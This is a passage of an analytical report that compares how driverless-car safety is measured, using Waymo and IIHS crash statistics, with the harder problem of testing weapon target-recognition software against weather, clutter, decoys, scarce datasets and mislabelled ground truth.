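A scenario library is a collection of situations that a car has to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Testers can run each one many times instead of waiting for it to happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that they had not known about.

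It takes very few trials to show that a system is this bad, so scenario tests are an efficient way to reject one. Passing them proves less, and RAND testimony compared them to a driving test, which can demonstrate basic skills but cannot measure safety performance.

Accelerated testing uses staged situations to estimate a crash rate. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles. A simulator can stage this every ten miles and count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right average with far less driving if the simulator is realistic and the assumed frequency is correct. If cut-ins are really ten times as common, the estimated rate of these crashes will be a tenth of the true rate.

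Many developers also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires one but sets no maximum crash rate. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says it checks each new software version against acceptance criteria before release and uses crash data afterwards to test whether that process works. A safety case can combine evidence that no single statistic captures, and it helps critics find gaps. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and the developer usually writes the argument.

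Waymo also released its cars in stages. It opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Each stage exposed more people to the cars but supplied data that no test track could.

### What Waymo's mileage has shown

Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million miles without a human driver (*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*). By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as three injuries per million miles, about four times the national human rate in the RAND report, so the record could not show that the cars were safer than people.

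The evidence is much stronger now. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, and it covers 56.7 million miles. In that study, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer intersection crashes than human drivers would have had, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

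That mileage almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if no one dies over that distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its total also combines miles driven by many software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group.

These comparisons come from the company. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made an independent one. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compares the 64 crashes it counted in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas.

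| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | Not given |

The overall rate was 68 percent lower than for human drivers, and chance can't plausibly explain that. The cyclist rate could be anywhere from much lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced only about one fatal crash, so having none is little evidence that the cars are safer. The results for individual cities also vary in how certain they are. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly above the human one, but it was based on two crashes. Collision Repair Mag puts the distance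 driven there at about 555,000 miles, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

Comparing even recorded crashes required judgement, because companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes from all companies and decided that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22 percent of them. The human benchmark is also uncertain. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than the human benchmark in both analyses, but the choice of benchmark affects how large the improvement looks.

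Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash rates don't count the times driverless cars pass school buses, block emergency vehicles or add to congestion. Teoh and colleagues add that human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them does not make a car "safe", and that the results may not hold in new cities or for other companies. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies release little or no mileage data. Cruise, which has since closed, therefore has no rate, although the same data include 41 comparable crashes of its driverless cars.

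### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Waymo's cars add millions of miles of evidence every week, but an army may fire a weapon only a few dozen times before fielding it. The first operational test phase of the Small Diameter Bomb II had 59 releases. Even if every bomb had gone to the right kind of target and the releases had been independent, the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 5 percent.

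A car crash also leaves damaged vehicles, sensor recordings and often a police report. A missile may destroy both a truck and the evidence of whose it was, in territory the attacker can't visit. Armies have no equivalent of the 222 billion human-driven miles either, because nobody records every civilian truck a soldier looked at and correctly left alone. Testers can fill part of that gap by showing trained observers the same images they give the software.

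An enemy is harder to deal with. Other drivers may be careless, but they rarely try to make a driverless car crash. An enemy who learns that the software ignores covered lorries will start covering military ones, and may put decoys where the software is likely to nominate them as targets. Importance sampling depends on knowing how often each situation occurs, and an enemy can change those frequencies in a week. An error rate from last year's strikes can become outdated for the same reason.

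Testers can still use part of the method if they keep the frequency of each vehicle type separate from its error rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that flatbed lorries make up 5 percent of the town's traffic and cause all the false nominations. A random sample of 200 vehicles would contain only about ten lorries. Testers would learn far more about the lorries by deliberately choosing 100 of them and 100 other vehicles. They could then weight the two error rates by 5 and 95 percent, or by the proportions found elsewhere.

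An army could also build up test mileage as Waymo did, without firing anything, by flying the sensor and software over ordinary roads in peacetime. A busy motorway can carry 24,000 vehicles a day, almost all of them civilian, so nearly every target the software nominated would be a mistake, and testers could check the few exceptions. They would need many roads, seasons and viewing angles to make the trials reasonably independent. Software that failed this test would be unfit for a crowded town, but software that passed might still fail there, because peacetime traffic contains few burnt-out cars, improvised armour or families fleeing with their belongings on the roof.

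Safety cases can be applied to weapons more easily, since a developer can set out the claims and evidence for a weapon as well as for a car. Armies can also learn from the lack of mileage data for most driverless cars. They would need to record how many vehicles the software examined as well as how many it wrongly nominated. Staged release is less useful. An army could first permit a weapon only over open sea or empty desert, where a mistake is less likely to hit a civilian, but a clean record there would show little because there would be almost no civilian vehicles to misidentify.

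## Why range results do not carry over to clutter, weather and decoys

The 15 percent false-positive rate in the imaginary test came from dry farmland in summer. If the same camera flies over a wet town in November, the rate could be well above 15 percent or below it, and testing more trucks in the same summer fields would not show which.

### Target, sensor and surroundings

Radar engineers usually group operating conditions by whether they concern the target, the sensor or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues mention the target's material, configuration and position of moving parts, such as a turret; the sensor's resolution and viewing angle; and camouflage and objects in the surroundings that hide part of the vehicle. Even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest radar echoes. Images of the same vehicle type then differ more from each other, and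 different types may become harder to tell apart.

A short list of conditions produces a very large number of combinations. A test might cover ten types of vehicle, each with its turret forward, its turret sideways, or extra equipment on its hull. Viewing them from 36 compass directions and four downward angles, on five kinds of ground, in four kinds of weather and at three levels of concealment would make 259,200 combinations. Running 299 error-free trials of each, enough to show an error rate below 1 percent, would take more than 77 million trials. *Performance prediction of quantized SAR ATR algorithms* calls it "intractable" to sample such a range of conditions fully in a test set.

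The designed experiments that Higdon recommended need far fewer trials, but they can miss some effects that depend on a combination of conditions. For example, whether a tree hides a truck depends on the viewing angle and the season together.

### How conditions change the picture

A truck parked half under a tree gives the software fewer features to measure, and the visible half may fit several classes equally well. Concealment can therefore cause misidentifications as well as misses.

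Towns cause particular trouble for radar, which places objects in the image according to how long their echoes take to return. The top of a tall building can be closer to the aircraft than the base, so the echo from the top appears over the street in front and covers any vehicles there, an effect called layover. The building also casts a radar shadow that hides any vehicles in it. Some pulses bounce off both a vehicle and a wall before returning, and the longer path can make a false copy of the vehicle appear elsewhere in the image.

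A thermal camera can distinguish a vehicle from the ground only if they differ in temperature or in how strongly their surfaces radiate heat. A parked truck warms faster than soil in the morning and cools faster in the evening, so their temperatures usually cross twice a day, and the truck almost vanishes from the image around those times. Heavy cloud and rain can keep the contrast low for much longer. A team that tests only at noon and midnight could get good results both times and miss the hours when the system fails.

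Snow can make a vehicle easier or harder to identify. An ordinary camera easily finds a dark truck on a white field, but fresh snow on the truck hides most of its colour and outline. Dust, heavy rain and falling snow scatter light and reduce contrast, especially at long range. Radar works in most weather, but moisture changes how strongly the ground and plants reflect the signal, so the same vehicle appears against a different background.

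Crews also weld cages onto their vehicles against drones, pile sandbags and logs on the hull, or drive with a damaged turret. Worrell, Parker and Bryant note that a radar system in service will meet variants of the vehicles in its training set. They describe earlier work in which images of the same vehicle type varied considerably for some types. A burnt-out tank may still look like a tank, so software could nominate it as a target although nobody has any reason to attack it.

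### Radar images of ten vehicles

The gap between easy and hard conditions is best documented for MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), an American collection of radar images. Sandia National Laboratory took the images in the 1990s, and the Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released a public set. The set shows vehicles from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The ten types researchers normally use are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), three armoured carriers (BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a scout car, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a military truck and a bulldozer.

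Keydel, Lee and Moore explained in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1996) that software which compares new images with measured examples can handle only the situations in its library. The MSTAR programme set out to develop software that predicts how a vehicle will look in a given situation. Its public images nevertheless became the main benchmark for neural networks, which learn from measured examples.

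In the standard test, developers train a system on radar images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test it on images of the same vehicle types taken at 15 degrees. Extended tests introduce further changes, such as a larger difference in angle, a different variant of the vehicle, added noise or partial concealment. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) averages the published results for the most common tests.

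| Test | Types of vehicle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one variant of each vehicle | 10 | 99.1% |
| Standard, several variants of two vehicles | 10 | 96.5% |
| Trained at 17 degrees, tested at 30 | 3 | 98.2% |
| Trained at 17 degrees, tested at 45 | 3 | 76.3% |

The last figure is worse than it looks, because guessing among three types would be right a third of the time. Individual methods ranged from 36 to 92 percent at 45 degrees. Methods are hard to compare on other tests because researchers have used more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones.

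These figures also don't measure how often the software would misidentify something. MSTAR includes one object that isn't a vehicle, a metal test shape called SLICY, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that most researchers leave it out. Every image in their tests then shows a vehicle that the software has to name, even if it is a bulldozer, so a program could score 99 percent and still label every civilian lorry as a T-72.

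### Recognising the grass

Part of the high score comes from the ground around the vehicles. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the MSTAR team often collected all the images of one vehicle type against the same background. All the images show flat grassland, but the grass varies in height, density and moisture, which affect the radar echo. A network can therefore learn which patch of grass goes with which vehicle. Researchers had warned about this by 2005.

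Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the check with a modern network. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image, leaving a 16-pixel frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With only the central part of the image, it scored 98.5 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for whole images. Because the vehicle alone is enough for a high score, the standard test cannot show how much a network trained on whole images relies on the ground.

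Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks rely on the background. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and background, replaced these regions with faint noise in every combination, and recorded how the network's score for the correct vehicle type changed. A region's contribution, known as its Shapley value, is the average change in score from restoring it, across every order in which the three regions can be restored. The background's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50 percent across eight networks. The network with the largest share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the background.

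Li and colleagues traced part of the effect to brightness. For each type of vehicle, the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness was similar in the training and test images. When the researchers randomised this ratio, the background contributed less, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

### New scenes and new angles

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. In its scene-change test, developers train on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and test on a factory, a town and woodland. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle removed, and on images showing only an 80-pixel square around the vehicle.

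| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing most of the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the network's errors. But changing the scene had lowered accuracy by 74 points, and most of that loss remained. One reason may be that the square still contained a lot of ground, since the median vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the square's area. Vehicles can also look different next to walls and trees. The experiment did not separate these possible causes.

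Shaya then tested the effect of viewing angle, using the same number of training images each time. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

The most worrying result for weapons concerns gaps in the training set. In one experiment, all 40 models had training images at 15 degrees, but only 30 had them at 60 degrees. When Shaya tested the other ten models at 60 degrees, accuracy was 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when no model had training images at that angle. The network labeled about 90 percent of the test images as one of the 30 models it had trained on at 60 degrees, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those models. Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but the experiment counted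 labels and did not report confidence scores.

An army could create the same gap by collecting steep views of enemy vehicles but not of civilian ones. The software might then label civilian trucks as military. Shaya did not test this, because every vehicle in the collection was civilian. The 22.8 percent accuracy in new scenes therefore reflects confusion between civilian models, and a weapon's false-positive rate could be much lower or higher. The study is also a single-author preprint that used one main network and one set of training choices.

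### Two official accounts

The experimental Air Force program that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, which was about 25 percent accurate but reported 90 percent confidence, had undergone a similar change in its data. According to Defense One, the program first worked with data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account cannot show which of them caused the failure. Shaya's results make it plausible that the angle was a large part of the cause.

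Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time. The figure for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, was about 60 percent, and it fell below 30 percent in snow. These numbers came from people in the military, without a published test report giving the number of images, the sensor or the depth of the snow. If "correctly identify" meant finding the tanks that were there, the drop in snow reflects missed tanks and does not include civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks.

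Published results since then do not single out snow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose image classifier, with no extra training for the task, on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier chose the right kind of vehicle in 81 percent of the pictures from the first video, where snow appeared often, 45 percent from the second, which had the poorest picture quality, and 88 percent from the third. Three videos are too few to separate the effects of snow, picture quality, viewing angle and type of vehicle. The researchers also labelled the vehicles from the pictures, so the labels themselves may be unreliable.

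The study's main purpose was to find patterns in a classifier's errors automatically. The method passes each test picture through a vision-language model, a neural network that turns pictures with similar content into similar lists of numbers. It subtracts the average list for that class of object, leaving numbers that mostly describe the surroundings, and groups pictures whose remaining numbers are similar. Another model describes each group in five words, and the testers check the classifier's accuracy on each group.

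Alblas and colleagues first tried this on photographs of dogs, where the classifier was 90 percent accurate overall. The method found a group of 14 pictures, described as cluttered and blurred, on which the classifier was only 71 percent accurate. When the researchers added artificial rain, snow, blur or black bars to the photographs, accuracy fell to 38 percent, and the method sorted the pictures largely by the kind of damage. It worked less well on military vehicles. It mostly grouped the Ukrainian pictures by video. It isolated the poor-quality video, but its description listed "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality. The researchers then combined these pictures with a set from public sources and one from field recordings in France and Norway, 2,197 pictures in all. Most of the 22 resulting groups each contained pictures from only one set.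 The researchers concluded that the method could help human analysts look for weaknesses but could not yet replace them.

### Decoys and disguise

Unlike weather, an enemy responds to a weapon's weaknesses. Suppose a certain kind of cover makes the software wrong half the time, and 1 percent of the test vehicles have it. The cover adds only half a percentage point to the test's average error rate. But an enemy that discovers the weakness may put that cover on every military vehicle in the area.

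Decoys worked long before software chose targets. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks and guns and hid the real ones. NATO said that September that it had hit 93 tanks, but Newsweek reported in 2000 that Air Force investigators could verify only 14. The episode shows that decoys can leave the ground truth uncertain even after a war, when investigators can visit the sites. It provides little evidence about the error rate of any software, because human crews and analysts made the identifications.

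In Ukraine both sides have used decoys on a large scale. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at Ukraine's wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Russia has covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A human analyst would probably still recognise it.

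Researchers have also designed patterns to fool a particular neural network. In 2017 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle from most angles. In 2020 researchers at TNO designed patches that hid aircraft from a detector in aerial photographs, but they added the patches digitally. Such patterns work best when the designer has access to the network or a similar one. Dirt, distance and changing light can weaken the patterns, so they would probably work less well in the field than in digital tests. Zhou and colleagues list similar manipulation, along with jamming, among the unsolved problems of radar recognition.

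An attack on an isolated decoy wastes a munition but need not hurt anyone. Disguise can be more dangerous for civilians because of how the attacker responds. If an enemy starts moving ammunition in covered lorries, the attacker may lower the threshold for covered lorries or retrain the software to nominate them. If that raised the false-positive rate from 1 to 3 percent in the example town with 2,000 civilian vehicles, the software would nominate 60 of them instead of 20.

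### Tests with an opposing team

Testers can look for such weaknesses before a war by letting an opposing team try whatever it likes. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how DARPA engineers spent several days training a robot on walking Marines so that it could detect Marines approaching it. They then asked eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

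Such a test can prove with very few trials that a weakness exists. If the eight attempts had been independent, they would have shown with 95 percent confidence that Marines who tried such tricks would get past at least 69 percent of the time. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so the attempts were not fully independent, but the conclusion that the detector was easy to evade hardly depends on the exact figure.

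The test cannot give an error rate for combat, because nobody knows how often soldiers would somersault on a battlefield, and they would do it more if they knew it worked. The opposing team's failure to fool the software is also weak evidence of safety, since a team with a week and some cardboard may miss something that an enemy finds after months of observation or by examining a captured weapon. Evaluators therefore need to know how much time the team had, what it knew about the software, which materials it could use and how many of its attempts failed. They also need to repeat the exercise after each major software update, because retraining can remove one weakness and create another.

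The Marines were trying to cause misses. A team looking for misidentifications would try to make the software nominate something harmless as a target, such as a bus with a pipe on its roof. Testers could also ask a team to hide military vehicles among civilian ones, let the developers adjust the software, and then measure the false-positive rate on the civilian vehicles again. Comparing the two rates would show how much countering the disguise raises the risk of misidentifying civilian vehicles. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons mentions "adaptive adversaries", but how often such adversaries succeed in a test depends heavily on how much freedom the opposing team has.

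### More data and more sensors

Developers can reply that a failure in new conditions is a reason to collect images in those conditions, and Shaya's experiments support this. A network trained only on images taken at 15 degrees was 22 percent accurate at 60 degrees. When half of the training images for a vehicle model came from 60 degrees instead, with the total unchanged, accuracy for that model was 69 percent. In a test at 45 degrees, the same change raised accuracy from 41 to 81 percent. The improvement did not extend to vehicle models without images at the new angle, so the new collection has to include civilian vehicles as well as military ones. Kinds of object that are absent from the training data are a harder problem.

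Larger general collections have helped less. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes, while a network pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 22.8 percent. In the official benchmark for ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X did better than the other network, with 19.5 percent against 16.5, but neither result is close to the scores in familiar scenes. Better methods can help on particular tests. At 45 degrees on MSTAR, the best method in Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's comparison reached 92 percent, about 15 points above the average.

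Combining sensors can also help, because different sensors fail in different conditions. Radar works at night and in most weather, a thermal camera can detect a warm engine, and an ordinary camera records colour and markings. A wooden rocket launcher that fools a camera may have no heat source and may reflect radar poorly, unless its builders add a heater and metal reflectors. Extra measurements from the same radar can be useful too. In the Lincoln Laboratory tests, adding polarisations greatly improved the detection of camouflaged vehicles.

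Using two sensors reduces misidentification less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 95 percent of targets and misclassify 1 percent of civilian vehicles as targets, and the system nominates only vehicles that both classify as targets. If their errors are independent, the joint false-positive rate is 0.01 percent and the detection rate is about 90 percent. In the town with 5 targets and 2,000 civilian vehicles, precision would rise from 19 to 96 percent. If the radar also misclassifies half of the civilian vehicles that the camera misclassifies, the false-positive rate is 0.5 percent and precision is only about 31 percent. Errors are likely to overlap when a civilian truck is the same model as a military one, because both sensors are then measuring the same shape. Testers therefore have to record both sensors' outputs for the same vehicles at the same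 time, because separate tests of each sensor cannot reveal the overlap.

Shaya suggests a simple safeguard against unfamiliar viewing angles. The aircraft already records the angle of every image, so the software can compare it with the angles in its training set and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. An army could set similar limits for the time of day, the range or the weather if it has tested where performance starts to fall. Setting such a limit for disguise is much harder, because the sensor may be unable to measure what lies under a tarpaulin.

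## Scarce and doubtful ground truth

Ground truth is fairly easy to establish on a range. The testers choose the vehicles, survey each one's position and fit satellite receivers to those that move. A scoring program can then look up which vehicle was at a given place and time. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly labelled the civilian vehicles in their radar images using records of where the team had put them and ordinary photographs of the scene. Some vehicles were too well hidden to label, so the collection leaves out the hardest cases.

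Unstaged footage has no such records, so human annotators draw a box around each vehicle in each frame and choose its class. They work from the same picture as the software, so a misleading picture can lead both to the same error. If annotators label a farmer's covered lorry as an army one, software trained on their labels will probably do the same, and the scoring program will count the answer as correct. Radar images are especially hard to label. Zhou and colleagues note that the work takes expertise, and that weak echoes, concealment and similar-looking classes can lead to missing or wrong labels.

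Analysts can sometimes supplement combat images with later intelligence, such as an intercepted radio call or footage from another drone. This helps most when it comes from an independent source. But an analyst may be studying a truck only because the software nominated it, and may therefore read ambiguous evidence as support for the nomination. If a second drone with the same software also nominates the truck, this can look like confirmation when both drones have made the same mistake.

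### What a label leaves out

A pickup can look the same whether it carries fighters or a family. An annotator can be certain it is a pickup and still not know whether an army may lawfully attack it, because that depends on how people are using it. Even if a system named every type of vehicle correctly in a test, the result would not show how often it would misidentify civilians.

Class names can obscure this. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) counts the pickup in a US Army infrared collection as one of two civilian vehicles. *FDCT* (2025) lists a pickup among the seven classes of "target vehicles" in a smaller infrared set of 461 image pairs, alongside a tank and an armoured personnel carrier. ATR researchers often call every vehicle in a collection a target, whatever it is used for.

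On a range, testers know the ground truth for certain because they assign the roles. They might put actors with rifles in five of ten identical pickups and actors with shopping in the other five. But the measured error rate would not apply to a real town, where some civilians carry rifles and some fighters hide theirs.

### If 2 percent of the labels are wrong

Suppose a test requires software to classify 1,000 vehicles as "target" or "not a target", and 20 of the test's labels are wrong. If the software's answers differ from the labels on 20 vehicles, its measured error rate is 2 percent. Its real error rate depends on how many of the wrong labels it matched.

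| Software errors hidden by a matching wrong label | Software errors that the test counted | Correct answers that the test counted as errors | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 4% |

In general, let e be the software's real error rate, l the share of wrong labels and b the share of vehicles on which both are wrong. The software and the labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured rate is d = (e − b) + (l − b), and

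e = d − l + 2b.

Testers know d and may be able to estimate l, but they cannot work out b from the scores. If the software's errors were independent of the labels' errors, a measured rate of 2 percent here would suggest that the software made no errors. For a given measured rate, the more errors the software shares with the labels, the higher its true error rate.

Wrong labels are common even in well-known test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten collections of images, text and sound. They used a trained model to flag labels that conflicted with its answers, then showed each flagged example to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten collections and was almost 6 percent for ImageNet,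 a standard set of photographs. These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged examples. The method is also likely to miss errors where the model agrees with the wrong label.

On mislabeled examples, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the networks' rankings on the two image sets they studied closely, but would have if more of the labels had been wrong. An army that chose software by its score on doubtful labels could therefore pick the program that best reproduced the annotators' mistakes.

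Wrong labels distort the measured detection rate more when targets are rare. In the example town with 5 targets and 2,000 civilian vehicles, annotators who labelled 2 percent of the civilian vehicles as targets would add 40 false targets to the 5 real ones. Software that identified every vehicle correctly would then appear to find only 5 of 45 targets, a detection rate of 11 percent.

Testers can recheck every disagreement between the software and the labels, because there are usually few. This keeps them from counting labeling mistakes against the software, but it misses cases where the software and the label are both wrong in the same way. To find those shared errors, testers also have to check a random sample of the agreements against something other than the image, such as ownership records. If 300 such checks turned up no mistakes, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the rate of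 shared errors among the agreements would be about 1 percent, by the rule of three.

### What the collections contain

In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) explain that real radar images are scarce because a training set would have to cover the full range of operating conditions for every target and every object that software might confuse with one. The researchers, some of whom work for the French defence ministry, consider this infeasible with real measurements and use simulation instead.

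Liu and colleagues report that more than half of published radar recognition studies still rely on MSTAR, the American collection from the 1990s. The table compares MSTAR with other collections that outside researchers can obtain.

| Collection | Sensor | Size | Military types | Civilian types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 1995 | Airborne radar | 14,557 images | 9 | 1 (a bulldozer) |
| US Army infrared collection, 2006 | Thermal and ordinary cameras | 514,800 frames | 8 | 2 |
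| Gotcha, 2012 | Airborne radar | Not listed | 0 | 13 |
| ATRNet-STAR, 2025 | Radar on a drone | 97,375 images | 0 | 40 |

The infrared collection consists of only 286 one-minute videos. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) describes the vehicles as driving in rough circles in front of the camera, at distances of one to five kilometres in a desert. Only researchers in NATO countries can use the collection, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024). The collection's only civilian vehicles are a pickup and a "sport vehicle". If testers cautiously counted each as one trial, a system that mistook neither for a target could still have a false-positive rate of up to 78 percent.

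ATRNet-STAR has far more civilian variety, with 40 types of vehicle (13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles). The team that built it, at China's National University of Defense Technology, reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The team kept the vehicles a set distance apart, left out car parks and flew mostly between 8 pm and 2 am, in light wind without rain or snow. Only 11 of the 40 types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes.

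None of these collections shows many military and many civilian types through the same sensor. Combining MSTAR with ATRNet-STAR would not solve the problem, because MSTAR's radar has a resolution of about 30 centimetres and ATRNet-STAR's 12 to 15. A network could get a nearly perfect score by using the sharpness of the image to separate military from civilian vehicles. The collections also lack the civilian objects typical of a war zone, such as aid convoys and tractors pulling families on trailers.

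Armies hold more images than they release. Only part of MSTAR, for example, is public. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the classified images show civilian vehicles, but armies have more reason to collect images of enemy equipment.

### Combat footage from Ukraine

Ukraine has far more labelled combat footage than these collections contain. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from the army's Delta combat system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Ukraine announced in March 2026 that it would open its battlefield data to allies, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. Britain became the first foreign partner in August, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Mukhina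 (2026) writes in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies may train software on the data, which must stay inside the protected platform.

Labels are much scarcer than footage. Five million frames would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, whereas the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train software on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

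The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the labelled objects, but no civilian class. Civilian vehicles may well appear in the frames unlabelled. A detector trained on these frames could learn to ignore the vehicles as background, but testers would have to identify and count them before calculating a false-positive rate. Much of the footage probably also comes from near the front, where few civilians remain.

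The ministry says software trained on this data detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in drone video, but gives no false-alarm rate. Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many targets there were. If analysts found 1,000 targets, the software detected 700 of them, and both missed another 200 under trees, the real detection rate would be 58 percent.

The head of one company that used the platform claimed a false-signal rate below 5 percent during training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays a New York Times report. If he meant 5 percent of nominations, precision would be 95 percent on that data. If he meant 5 percent of frames, a drone filming at 30 frames a second could produce 90 false signals a minute. A rate measured during training is also weak evidence of performance on new footage.

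### Off-the-shelf detectors on military images

A cheap way around the shortage would be to use detectors trained on civilian pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on new images from STORE, a European project to build a shared military image database. The study used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway, with labels for 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles included T-72 tanks, armoured carriers, and civilian cars and vans, and some were tiny in the image or partly hidden by trees. Only the project's partners have the data, so no publicly available detector can have been trained on it.

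The team compared six versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, with two versions of a different design called DETR. It tested each as downloaded, and again after extra training on VisDrone, a public set of drone images from Chinese cities. These are the best average-precision scores at the 50 percent overlap standard:

| | Drone images, France | Ground-level images, Norway |
|---|---|---|
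| As downloaded | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| After training on VisDrone | 27.1 | 21.9 |

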